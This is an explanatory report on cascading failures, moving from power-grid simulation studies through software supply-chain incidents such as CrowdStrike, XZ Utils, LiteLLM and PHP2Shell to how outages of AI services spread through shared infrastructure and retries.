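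Yang and colleagues distinguish primary failures from secondary ones. In these simulations, a primary failure occurs when a line overheats and shuts down. A secondary failure occurs when a line still works but no longer receives power because other lines are down. Reinforcing such a line would achieve nothing.

A link is all the lines that directly join the same two places. Only 10.8% of the links in the network ever had a primary failure, and 2.16% of the links accounted for about 85% of these failures. Secondary failures affected almost four times as many links and were more evenly distributed across the map. The locations of power outages would therefore be a poor guide to which lines spread the blackout.

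In any single snapshot, the vulnerable set was smaller still, averaging 48 of about 7,600 lines in Texas, or 0.6%. The sets overlapped much more than chance would explain, but few lines were vulnerable in every snapshot. The same disturbance could do no damage under some conditions and start a large cascade under others. Average cascade size varied by a factor of 10 to 100 across years, seasons and levels of demand. A test on a quiet day could therefore miss a serious weakness.

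The vulnerable lines were mostly in the well-connected core of the grid. Lines on dead-end branches almost never overloaded, because power rerouted from a failed line elsewhere does not pass through them. A line in the core usually has several others running parallel to it, and it takes on some of their power when they fail. This rerouting keeps customers supplied after a small failure, but it also spreads large ones. In one Texas snapshot, rerouted power was the sole cause of more than 98% of the primary failures.

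Yang and colleagues found that large cascades, in which customers lost at least 300 megawatts, tended to begin with failures close to one another and to the vulnerable set. Similarly, in Watts's threshold model, a failure spreads widely only if it reaches the nodes that fail easily.

The distribution of simulated cascade sizes agreed well with records of 5,227 real cascades in western North America, and the largest simulated blackouts were consistent with a national record of 93 large ones. But these checks concern only the size of cascades. They do not confirm that the lines that failed most often in the simulations also fail most often in reality. The simulations also simplify the physics, for example by treating voltage as constant.

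The practical advice is to strengthen lines that have already had primary failures, since the same few lines are likely to fail again. Yang and colleagues warn that this could create new weak points, because a stronger line may pass the overload on to other lines.

### Parts that fail together

To predict the size of a cascade, engineers need to know how often parts fail together, as well as how often each part fails. If ten lines each fail in 10% of cascades, an average of one fails per cascade, whether or not their failures are linked. But the chance of losing all ten is one in ten billion if they fail independently, and one in ten if they always fail together.

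Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017), in *Vulnerability and co-susceptibility determine the size of network cascades*, looked for such groups in the Texas grid. They simulated 5,000 cascades for each of 24 snapshots of the grid and compared the variance in cascade size with what independent failures would produce. The variance was larger in every snapshot, ranging from 18% larger to almost 40 times as large.

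They then measured how strongly the failures of each pair of lines were correlated, filtered out correlations that could be due to chance, and grouped the lines that tended to fail together. This gave 171 groups over the 24 snapshots. More lines usually belonged to such groups when demand peaked. Lines in the same group weren't necessarily neighbours, and the groups weren't visible on an ordinary map of the grid.

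To test whether the groups mattered, the researchers built a much simpler statistical model. It contained only each line's probability of failure and the correlations within groups, with no information about electricity. In 21 of the 24 snapshots, its cascade sizes were statistically indistinguishable from those of the full simulation. The three exceptions occurred under heavy load, when an accurate forecast would be most useful. Yang and colleagues suspect that the simple model failed there because it only includes correlations between pairs.

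As with simultaneous outages, the correlations alone don't show whether particular lines fail together because of a cascade or a common cause. A planner can use the groups to estimate how bad a cascade might get, but needs to know why the lines in a group fail together before deciding how to break it up.

### Why a map of connections can mislead

This simulation requires data on line capacities, generators and demand. A map of what is connected to what is much easier to obtain, and many researchers have tried to rank components from the map alone. For instance, they might count each node's neighbours, or the shortest routes across the network that pass through it. Engineers call these measures topological because they use only the pattern of connections.

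Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, checked such measures against a model of how power flows. They used 40 areas of the eastern US grid and one standard test network. From each, they removed up to ten nodes, either at random or according to a rule such as the number of neighbours or the amount of power carried. They measured the damage in three ways:

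- the average number of steps between two nodes, which rises as routes disappear
- connectivity loss, the average share of generators that a node can no longer reach
- the size of the blackout in a simulated cascade, in which overloaded lines switch off and power redistributes itself

On average, the three measures showed similar trends, and targeted removals did more damage than random ones. But the measures agreed poorly on individual cases. Connectivity loss had a correlation of 0.477 with blackout size, so it explained less than a quarter of the variation. Many removals that cut off under 10% of the connections to generators still caused very large blackouts.

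The measures also identified different nodes as the most dangerous, so a utility with money to protect ten substations could end up with three different lists. The most dangerous nodes were those on the largest number of shortest routes when judged by the number of steps, those with the most neighbours when judged by connectivity loss, and those carrying the most power in the flow model.

An earlier topological study by Wang and Rong, which drew attention from government and the press, concluded that failures at lightly loaded nodes could cause disproportionately large blackouts. In the flow model of Hines and colleagues, removing ten of the least-used nodes blacked out 5% of demand on average, compared with 20% for ten random nodes. They note that Wang and Rong measured load differently, so they did not repeat the earlier study exactly.

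The mismatch arises because many topological models move a failed node's load to its nearest neighbours, while electricity in a real grid follows Kirchhoff's laws, which govern how current divides among all the available routes. Hines and colleagues illustrate this with a small network in which one node fails. The power moves to two nodes on another route, and one of the failed node's neighbours ends up carrying nothing. Motter and Lai's overload model has the same weakness when applied to electricity, because it sends all traffic along the shortest routes.

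Hines and colleagues compared models only with one another, not with real blackouts, so their results do not prove that the flow model is right. Still, the flow model includes known physics that the maps leave out, and a closely related type of simulation later reproduced the sizes of real cascades. Records of past failures can provide another check because they don't rely on any theory of how power moves. Yang and colleagues' grouping method can use these records instead of simulated ones. But large cascades are rare, so a record long enough to show which parts fail together may cover decades in which the grid itself has changed.

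A map still helps narrow the search. The simulations of the US and Canadian grid suggest that engineers can ignore dead-end branches when looking for lines likely to overload. But only 7% to 19% of the better-connected links ever suffered a primary failure, and finding them required a model of the flows.

### From power grids to AI services

Some of these methods carry over to AI easily. A company can run an N-1 test by switching off one AI supplier at a time and checking that its work continues. It can repeat the test at its busiest hour, because a backup that works under light load may fail under heavy load. After an incident, it can separate the services that broke from those that stopped only because their supplier failed.

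Getting a complete list of components is a bigger problem. The simulations of the North American grid relied on detailed filings that US grid companies make to a federal regulator. With AI services, important suppliers may be hidden behind other suppliers. If a company's main supplier and its backup run on the same base model, the company can pass an N-1 test of its contracts and still lose both at once. A worst-case search would also miss the shared model if nobody had listed it, because the search can only remove listed components.

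AI services also have no equivalent of Kirchhoff's laws, which let engineers calculate where current will go when a power line fails. Where an AI service's work goes after a failure depends on contracts, prices and software settings. Some firms have an automatic backup, some wait, and some keep resending the same request. A researcher could learn a good deal by collecting firms' failover settings, but any firm can change these in an afternoon. Unlike a grid simulation, which can rely on physics, a simulation of AI outages would therefore have to rely on assumptions about how firms behave.

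People also adapt in ways that power lines do not. A clerk can read a claim form when the software is down, so a model that ignores such substitutes will exaggerate the harm. But if thousands of firms switch to the same rival service, they may overload it. Firms also change suppliers or add backups after each outage, so past failures are a weaker guide than they are for a grid, where the same line may stay in place for decades. A service that failed often last year may have few users left, and the one they moved to has no record of failing under its current load.

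## What do software supply-chain incidents show about reach and speed?

The most detailed records of one supplier's fault reaching many users come from ordinary software. Programmers seldom write all of a product's code themselves. They download packages of ready-made code from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Each package has one or more maintainers, who can publish new versions. These packages, together with commercial programs and their updates, make up a product's software supply chain. After a serious incident, the company or registry often publishes a post-mortem with times to the minute, so readers can compare how far and how fast faults spread and what stopped them.

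### How much an ordinary package trusts

In March 2016, the developer Azer Koçulu removed 273 packages from npm after a dispute over the name of one of them. One of the removed packages was left-pad, 11 lines of code that pad text to a given length. Many large projects depended on it, usually through several other packages, and their installations began to fail. npm's figures, as reported by BTW Media, were hundreds of failures a minute and about two and a half hours of disruption. Another developer soon published a working copy under a new version number, but some packages required the exact old version, so the failures continued until npm restored the original. In its own account, npm said the removal had disrupted many thousands of developers and admitted that it lacked safeguards. Koçulu had used a feature open to every maintainer, and no attack was involved.

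In *Small World with High Risks*, Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues (2019) measured how common such dependence was in npm, using its records up to April 2018, when it held 676,539 packages. They defined a package's reach as the number of other packages that depend on it directly or indirectly. They also counted the packages that each one depends on directly or indirectly. A package implicitly trusts all of these, since any of them could break it or bring in malicious code. The average package had 2.8 direct dependencies but implicitly trusted 79 packages and 39 maintainers, so a developer who added a few packages would typically get dozens more that they had never looked at.

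The average number of packages that each package trusts doesn't show where the chokepoints are. If five packages all depend on a sixth, each of them trusts only one other package, but a fault in the sixth reaches all five. On npm, the five packages with the greatest reach each affected between 134,774 and 166,086 others, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the registry. Control over packages was also concentrated. In 2018, 391 maintainers could each affect more than 10,000 packages, up from 59 in 2015, and a group of 20 could reach more than half of all packages. This concentration also makes protection easier. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that vetting about 140 maintainers would halve the risk from hijacked accounts.

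These counts are more than eight years old, and npm has grown several times over since then, so the figure of 79 is a rough guide to the present. Some newer studies haven't repeated the counts. *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* (2026), for example, is a survey of attitudes, in which developers worried about popular packages that nobody maintains and about security warnings so frequent that real ones are missed.

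Reach also overstates the immediate effect of one bad release, because many developers lock each package they depend on to an exact version. A new release doesn't affect them until they choose to install it. But Zimmermann and colleagues point out that locking keeps out fixes too.

### Updates that install themselves

With locked versions, a person has to act before a supplier's mistake can reach the user's computer. Automatic updates remove that step. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, and it regularly sends out small files that help the software recognise new attacks. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), CrowdStrike released one such file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. Computers that received the file crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but by then it had affected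 about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included many at airlines, hospitals and banks.

The fault was a small mismatch between a detection feature that expected 21 inputs and a program that supplied only 20. SecurityWeek lists two other causes that CrowdStrike found, a flaw that let the program read beyond the data it had been given and the lack of a test that would have revealed the problem. The mismatch had been in the software since February but did no harm until a file used the 21st input. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* adds that computers running Linux or macOS did not use the file and kept working. A company with a mixture of systems would have lost only some of its machines.

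Repairs took much longer than the spread. Many of the crashed computers couldn't stay on long enough to download the corrected file, so staff had to fix them by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update. A staged release would have limited the damage. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the computers that eventually crashed, and waited to see what happened, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

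The crashes were a common-cause failure because the same faulty file caused all of them. The cascade came afterwards, when airlines that had lost their computers cancelled flights, which stranded crews and passengers elsewhere.

Crashing computers attract attention within minutes, but a harmful update can also spread without visible trouble. In 2020, intruders hid malicious code in official updates from SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software. SolarWinds sent out the updates from March to June, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. Nobody raised the alarm until December, when the security company FireEye traced a break-in on its own network to the software. The US government later found that the intruders had gone on to break into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, less than 1% of the customers who had received the code. Choosing so few targets probably helped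 the intruders stay hidden. The number of infected systems is therefore a poor measure of harm, since a few well-chosen victims can matter more than thousands of others.

### From one stolen key to the next

In both of those cases, a single supplier sent a fault straight to its customers. Malware that hit npm in late 2025 instead spread from developer to developer. It stole publishing keys from those who installed an infected package, then used the keys to publish infected versions of their own packages. The first wave, in September, affected more than 500 packages before npm removed them. A second wave in November reached about 800 packages within days and exposed stolen passwords and keys in more than 25,000 code repositories. The branching model fits this kind of cascade well, with R as the average number of other packages that each infected package infects. Maintainers with many packages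 raise R, and short-lived keys lower it because a stolen key soon stops working.

The same pattern reached AI tools in 2026. LiteLLM is a package that lets a program send requests to many companies' AI models through one interface. Its developers used Trivy, a tool that checks software for security flaws, in their release process. In March, attackers compromised Trivy, and on 24 March they published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, which stole passwords and keys from the computers that installed them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) identifies the Trivy compromise as the probable origin of the attack. Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, reported the malicious versions the same day to a security mailing list, where members were already warning that the Trivy breach seemed to be growing.

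PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions. The first warning came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI took another 1 hour 12 minutes to quarantine the package and stop further downloads. LiteLLM's account says the versions were available for only about 40 minutes. PyPI's longer timeline is more credible because PyPI runs the registry and because the security firm Integrity360 puts the upload at 10:39 UTC and the discovery at 11:48, 69 minutes later. The malware was discovered partly by luck, when a mistake in its code crashed the computer of researchers who had installed it.

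Developers normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,700 times a minute. The malicious versions averaged about 780 downloads a minute, so PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations weren't set to a specific version and took the newest one. LiteLLM's official ready-to-run server image did specify its versions, so its users were safe. The figure of 119,000 isn't a count of victims, because one company's automated systems may download the same package many times in an hour.

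Some of those affected had never chosen LiteLLM but got it through other packages, such as tools for building AI agents. Others may have adopted it as a precaution against depending on one AI provider, because it makes failover between providers easier. But all their requests then pass through LiteLLM, and the keys to every provider are often stored in the same place, so the precaution can create a new chokepoint.

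By 16:00 UTC, LiteLLM (2026) and PyPI had deleted the malicious versions, and a review of the previous 20 versions found no sign of tampering. LiteLLM paused new releases and published a clean version on 30 March. The stolen keys still worked after the deletion, so each affected user had to replace theirs. The Trivy breach also led to malicious releases of telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services, which stayed available for 3 hours 42 minutes. According to the blog SaltData, the group behind the LiteLLM attack attacked again at the end of April through lightning, a popular package for training AI models.

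PyPI has required maintainers to use two-factor authentication since the start of 2024, but the attackers had a stolen publishing key and didn't need to log in. LiteLLM and telnyx have since switched to keys that expire quickly. This makes a repeat attack harder but doesn't reduce the number of people who depend on either package.

### Flaws that wait for years

Log4j is a free code library that Java programs use to record their activity. In 2013, its developers added a feature with a flaw that let outsiders run their own code on a server. Nobody reported the flaw to them until November 2021. It became public on 9 December under the name Log4Shell, and attacks multiplied within hours. The flaw didn't need to spread, because the library was already inside products all over the world. Google researchers found more than 17,000 affected packages in the main Java registry, most of which used Log4j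 only through other packages. Many companies therefore had to find out whether they used it before they could fix it, and one US federal department spent 33,000 hours on the problem.

A US government review board concluded in 2022 that vulnerable copies of Log4j would stay in use for perhaps a decade or longer. It also found that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted. A latent flaw exposes everyone who runs the software at once, but the harm depends on who learns of it first and how quickly they can use it.

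Attackers sometimes learn of a flaw before the software's makers do. SaltData reports that attackers were using a flaw in cPanel, a program for managing websites, by 23 February 2026, 64 days before its makers published a fix. The makers released the fix about 28 hours after confirming the flaw. Nearly all of the response time was spent on detection, so an instant repair would have shortened the exposure by little more than a day.

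### A backdoor that one engineer noticed

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found in most versions of Linux. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining the project's trust and became a maintainer. The version released on 24 February 2024 contained a backdoor that could have given its creator access to a very large number of servers.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins to a test computer took about half a second longer than usual and investigated. He published his discovery of the backdoor on 29 March, five weeks after the release. Linux distributors then withdrew the affected versions, and no one has found evidence that the backdoor was used.

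Freund's persistence mattered, but so did how slowly new versions of XZ reach users. Linux distributors usually try out new software in test editions for months before they put it in the stable editions that most servers run. The backdoor had reached only test and fast-moving editions when Freund found it. If XZ had updated itself on every server, as CrowdStrike's software did, the backdoor would have reached those servers well within the five weeks before Freund found it.

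### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs about 70% of websites. Two flaws in it, together known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a web server without a password. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that the flaws had existed for more than a decade. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, gives the PHP Foundation's explanation for the delay in fixing them. The foundation is the nonprofit that supports the language. An outside audit had found one of the flaws in 2024, but every proposed fix risked breaking other software, and the small security team could not agree on one. At the time, nobody knew how to use the flaw to break into a server.

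Both flaws had gone unfixed for years when a researcher at the security firm Calif reported them on 11 August 2026, after reviews that used AI services from Anthropic and OpenAI. The report included proof that the flaws were dangerous. OpenAI and two security companies also found them in their own audits, which suggests that attackers with similar tools could have found them too.

The PHP Foundation gave the fix to large hosting companies and software distributors in confidence, so they could protect their customers before the flaws became public. Details started to leak about two days before the release, and Calif mistakenly published a video that revealed more. Then Chainguard, one of the distributors, shipped the fix early. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified this. Barnes (2026) disputes these reports in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*. The PHP Foundation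 objected that attackers could study Chainguard's fix while everyone else was still waiting for theirs.

The emergency fixes came out on 21 October. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that banks in Japan went offline too. But the expected wave of break-ins did not happen. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) covers attempts from 1,187 internet addresses between 21 and 25 October. Half of them sent only one request, and the company knew of no publicly confirmed break-in.

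This is probably because most of the attack programs in circulation worked only under laboratory conditions. On a normally configured server, a standard memory protection hindered them. Quick repairs cannot explain it, because more than 41 million PHP services were still running affected versions on 22 October, against about 1 million with the fix, according to figures in Greig's *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability* (2026). Whittaker gives some credit to the confidential distribution of the fix, which protected many of the largest hosts, but also thinks the internet was lucky.

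Smaller attacks did succeed. On 26 October, the US cybersecurity agency added both flaws to its list of those under active attack. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* also reported that attacks were confirmed but not widespread. On 28 October, decoy servers run by a security company recorded two successful break-ins, which GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) traces to a single address. In a more serious case, hackers linked to China took over 24 firewalls and entered a network connected to the US government, according to Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026).

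In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The small number of known break-ins doesn't settle the question, since the shutdowns and early fixes may have prevented others. The shutdowns did show that a response can itself cause an outage, because customers lose access to a bank that goes offline to avoid an attack.

### Slowing bad updates without slowing repairs

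These cases differ most in how long the fault took to spread and how long it went unnoticed:

| Incident | Fault and route | Reach | Time to spread | Time to detection | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left-pad, 2016 | Package removed from npm | Many thousands of developers | Minutes | Minutes | npm restored the package |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Malicious code in official updates | Up to 18,000 customers | About 3 months | Almost 9 months | FireEye investigated its own break-in |
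| Log4Shell, 2021 | Old flaw in a shared library | Over 17,000 Java packages | Already in place | 8 years | Fixes, though some copies remain |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Backdoor in a new version | Mostly test editions of Linux | 5 weeks, cut short | 5 weeks | One engineer's discovery |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty automatic update | About 8.5 million computers | 78 minutes or less | 78 minutes or less | Withdrawal, then repairs by hand |
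| npm malware, 2025 | Stolen publishing keys | Over 500 packages, then about 800 | Days | Days or less | npm removed the packages |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | Malicious new versions | Over 119,000 downloads | 2.5 hours | 1 hour 19 minutes | PyPI's quarantine |
| PHP, 2026 | Old flaws in the language | Over 41 million exposed services | Already in place | Years | Emergency fixes and weak attack programs |

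Waiting to install helps against a bad update, but a latent flaw calls for updating quickly. PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that blocks the installation of any package version until it has been public for a set time, such as three days. That would have kept out both malicious versions of LiteLLM, which PyPI quarantined within hours, but it would not have helped SolarWinds' customers, whose updates looked normal for months.

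Delaying an update is harmful when it repairs a latent flaw. When WordPress, a program for building websites, also had a critical flaw in July 2026, it forced automatic updates on the affected versions because the flaw was so severe, according to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026). PHP had no comparable way to reach its users, many of whom get it through a hosting company or as part of another product. Greig cites an estimate that about half of the vulnerable PHP systems may never receive a fix. An update channel like the one that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024 would have been very useful for distributing the PHP fix.

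As a compromise, PyPI's approach lets security fixes skip the cooldown, which works if someone can reliably tell them from other releases. Cooldowns also depend on other people installing new releases first. PyPI expects researchers to examine new packages during the wait, but the LiteLLM malware was discovered when it crashed a computer that had installed it. If everyone waited three days, some discoveries like this would come three days later.

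Staged releases avoid part of this problem by sending an update to a small group first, so the supplier can watch for trouble. They work best for faults that appear quickly. CrowdStrike's crashes would have been obvious in the first group, but SolarWinds' malicious code would have passed through every stage. Replacing the AI model behind an API is also an automatic update. A staged release might miss a new model that gives plausible wrong answers, though it would soon reveal one that returns errors.

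The CrowdStrike case also shows that the two types of fault can combine. The mismatch in the software went unnoticed for five months, and then an automatic update triggered it on millions of computers within 78 minutes. Earlier updates had gone well, but none had used the broken part.

### The incidents nobody wrote up

Failures that stay small rarely get a post-mortem. If a supplier's own tests catch a bad update, customers may never hear of it. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day. Most of the malware it finds is in new packages, not in established ones like LiteLLM, and few of these cases get an incident report. Famous incidents are therefore much more likely than faults in general to have spread widely, so nobody can use them to estimate how likely the next fault is to spread widely. XZ is an exception, a contained failure that became famous because so much could have gone wrong.

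The record also omits undiscovered attacks. People found the XZ backdoor because it caused a half-second delay, and the LiteLLM malware because of a programming mistake. A more careful attacker might have avoided both clues. The known attacks may not have hit the most dangerous targets, either. In 2018, an attacker gained control of event-stream, an npm package that 5,466 others depended on. Zimmermann and colleagues found 1,165 packages with at least as great a reach.

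## How does the failure of one AI service reach other businesses?

A company that uses a hosted AI model depends on every service between its customers and the data centre that runs the model. If one of these services stops, the company's product can stop within seconds, even though nothing on its own computers has changed. With a faulty software package, by contrast, each company that installs it has a copy of the fault on its own computers.

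### Five services behind one answer

Suppose a customer asks an online furniture shop's chat assistant about a late delivery. The browser first needs network services. The domain name system (DNS) turns the shop's web address into the numerical address of a server, and a company such as Cloudflare usually blocks attacks and delivers pages from a nearby computer. The question then reaches the shop's application, which runs in a cloud region, a group of data centres that a company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) operates in one area. The application looks up the order and passes the question to a routing layer, or AI gateway, which chooses a model and calls its API. The answer returns by the same route.

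If the network services, the cloud region, the application, the gateway and the model API are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, the availability of the whole dependency chain is

0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 = 0.995

Each service is down for about 8.8 hours a year, but the assistant is down for almost 44.

Some AI services fall short of 99.9% availability. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives the companies' own figures for 90 days in 2026 as 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Anthropic's chat site, claude.ai. If the shop's model API did no better than claude.ai, the chain's availability would be 99.0%, and the assistant would be down for about 87 hours a year. The real chain is also longer than five, because the model's provider has its own network services and data centres.

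The gateway is especially important because an organisation may use one for all its departments. Duke IT's *AI Gateway* (2026) records a disruption at Duke University on 5 September 2026 that involved Anthropic's models and lasted until the evening.

### How retries overload a healthy service

When a request fails, most software tries again. Retrying works well for a brief fault that affects few requests, but it adds work when a service is already overloaded.

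Suppose an AI provider can answer 120 requests a second and normally receives 100. A competitor fails, and its customers' failover systems send another 50, so the provider cannot answer 30 of the 150 requests it receives each second. If the customers' software tries each request up to three times, the provider soon receives about 289 attempts a second from only 150 original requests. It then uses some of its capacity to reject requests or to answer customers who have stopped waiting, so it gives fewer than 120 useful answers a second. Retries at several layers multiply, so if the application and the gateway each try three times, a single click can produce nine calls to the model.

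A provider has several ways to survive an overload, unlike a node in Motter and Lai's load model. A queue holds the extra requests until there is room. Queues suit short surges, because with 30 too many requests each second, the queue grows to 1,800 in a minute and a new request has to wait 15 seconds. A rate limit, which caps how many requests each customer may send, turns the excess away with little computing work. The provider can also reduce its service, for example by giving shorter answers. If those take two-thirds of the work, the same servers can handle 180 requests a second, enough for everyone.

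The customers' software can help by waiting longer before each new attempt and by varying the wait so that thousands of programs don't all retry at once. It can also include a circuit breaker, which stops calling a failing service and occasionally tests it with a single request.

These safeguards need careful design too. In an incident report, OpenAI describes a half-hour disruption of its API on 4 March 2026 that began with a circuit breaker pausing the system that assigns computing capacity to models. During the pause, another automated system kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the breaker released, all the changes ran at once and took many of the programs that run the models out of service.

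### One empty record at AWS

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how an empty DNS record disrupted its Northern Virginia region for more than 14 hours on 19 and 20 October 2025. DynamoDB is a database that many customers and many of AWS's own services use. One program regularly writes a plan for which servers should receive the database's traffic. Three identical programs in separate locations apply these plans to the DNS records, so that if one fails, the others can continue.

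That night, one of the three programs was unusually slow to apply an old plan. Meanwhile, a second program applied a newer plan and began to delete outdated ones. The slow program had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but that check was out of date by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, so it replaced the new plan with the old one. The second program then deleted the old plan, which left the address pointing to no servers. The extra programs that AWS had added for safety had made this fault possible. The automation could not repair the record, so engineers had to do it by hand.

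Engineers identified the DNS problem after 50 minutes and restored the record after 2 hours 37 minutes, but dealing with the consequences took about 12 more hours. AWS starts new virtual servers through a system that must keep renewing a claim, or lease, on each physical machine, and many leases had expired while the database was unreachable. When the database came back, the system tried to renew so many leases that the attempts timed out and rejoined the queue, so it made no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this, and the leases recovered only after engineers limited new work and restarted machines to clear the queues.

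Failover then caused a further problem. New servers were receiving their network settings late, so automatic checks marked healthy equipment as faulty and removed it from service. This left some customers without enough capacity for their traffic until engineers turned off automatic failover.

The reach of the outage depended on how each customer used AWS. Virtual servers that were already running kept working, and customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use those copies. But some people far from Virginia lost access to Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, because it checked their user groups through Virginia. Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* lists ChatGPT, Slack and Snapchat among the services disrupted.

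### One oversized file at Cloudflare

A month later, a file for a machine-learning model caused a similar failure at Cloudflare. The model estimates whether each visitor to a website is a person or a bot, and the file lists the traits, or features, the model uses. Cloudflare generates a new file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network, because attackers change their methods quickly. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the software could accept at most 200.

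In its post-mortem, Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC on 18 November. The change made a query return duplicate entries, which took the file over the limit, and the software that handled customers' traffic crashed when it read the file. Errors began at 11:28. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), which draws on automated monitoring, found that a large share of the Cloudflare-dependent services it tracked were returning errors within minutes. Having servers around the world gave Cloudflare little protection because they all received the same file.

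An automated test detected the problem after three minutes, but engineers did not stop the faulty files until 14:24. They first suspected an attack because the network kept recovering and failing again, and because Cloudflare's status page also went down, although it ran on another company's systems. The network kept recovering because the database change had reached only some machines, so good and bad files alternated, and the status page failure turned out to be a coincidence.

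A good file restored most traffic by 14:30. People who had been unable to log in to Cloudflare's control panel then all tried again, and the backlog and retries slowed the panel until about 15:30.

A staged release could have caught this fault, as it could have caught the one in CrowdStrike's 2024 update. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports another outage on 5 December, which affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare has since built a system that releases such files in stages and automatically withdraws them if problems appear.

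### Three AI services down in one morning

On the morning of 3 September 2026, US time, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had outages. Walker noted that day in *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) that such outages are common, but that it was unusual for all three services to go down at once. The times below, in UTC, come from the companies' status pages and statements and from outside monitoring of Gemini, as reported in CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and Tauschek.

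| Service | Trouble began | Recovery | Cause given by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | About 13:23 | 16:16 | "Infrastructure issue" |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 13:30 | Shortly after 17:00 | Outage at its Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | 14:43 | Fix at 15:17, incident closed at 16:55 | Routing error |
| Gemini (Google) | About 14:45 | About 15:15 | None, as Google reported no incident |

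Nobody has established a common cause for all of these outages. Shared infrastructure is the most likely explanation for Claude and Grok, which failed within minutes of each other. Bell (2026), in *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*, reported that SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business that runs Grok, apologised to its "compute partners", the companies that rent its computing power. According to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*, Anthropic had rented all the capacity of one SpaceX data centre, Colossus 1, although it also uses Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

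The following week, 杨 relayed reporting by The Information in *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式* that construction work had accidentally hit a power line serving the Memphis site. According to the article, SpaceX said the outage had affected Anthropic and Google as well as Grok. Anthropic did not name a data centre in its own statement. Citing Anthropic's status page, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* that staff identified the cause within 15 minutes but needed more than two further hours to fix it. This timing would fit a loss of machines that Anthropic could not repair itself, but also other faults.

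The Memphis outage does not explain the trouble at OpenAI. No published evidence connects ChatGPT to that site, and AWS, Microsoft's Azure cloud and Cloudflare reported no broad failure at the time. ITPro mentions a theory, popular on the social network X, that people who had lost Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The order of events fits, since ChatGPT failed more than an hour after the others. But OpenAI applied its fix at 15:17, while Claude and Grok were still down, and a simple overload should have lasted longer because their users still needed a substitute. The theory remains possible, because OpenAI has not explained what triggered the routing error, and its status page later showed a second period of errors. Gemini's brief trouble also coincided almost exactly with the first half-hour of ChatGPT's outage, as it would if ChatGPT's users had tried Gemini next.

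The overlap between the ChatGPT and Claude outages on 3 September could plausibly have been a coincidence. If the two services failed independently at the rates Notebookcheck gives, both would be down together for about 11 minutes a year. The overlap on 3 September lasted at least 34 minutes, about three years' worth. But overlaps should be more frequent than that estimate, because companies tend to change their software, and customers use it most, during the same working hours. Cloudflare's engineers had already seen how misleading a coincidence can be when their status page went down.

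The evidence best supports a common-cause failure, in which one power failure hit both Grok and Claude, followed by an outage at OpenAI that was either separate or the next step in a cascade. The dependence on SpaceX continues. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that renting out AI compute now brings in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. 杨 adds that SpaceX's first two data centres opened with only a fraction of the backup equipment that other large cloud companies install, and that new managers are adding more.

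### What user reports can measure

Companies choose what to report on their status pages, while Downdetector collects reports from people who have problems with online services. Its operator, Ookla, analysed 3.72 million reports from the United States between 1 January 2025 and 16 April 2026. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) summarises the results. Ookla counted a disruption day whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. The combined total of disruption days for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 16 in the last quarter and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for 7, Copilot for 3 and ChatGPT for 2.

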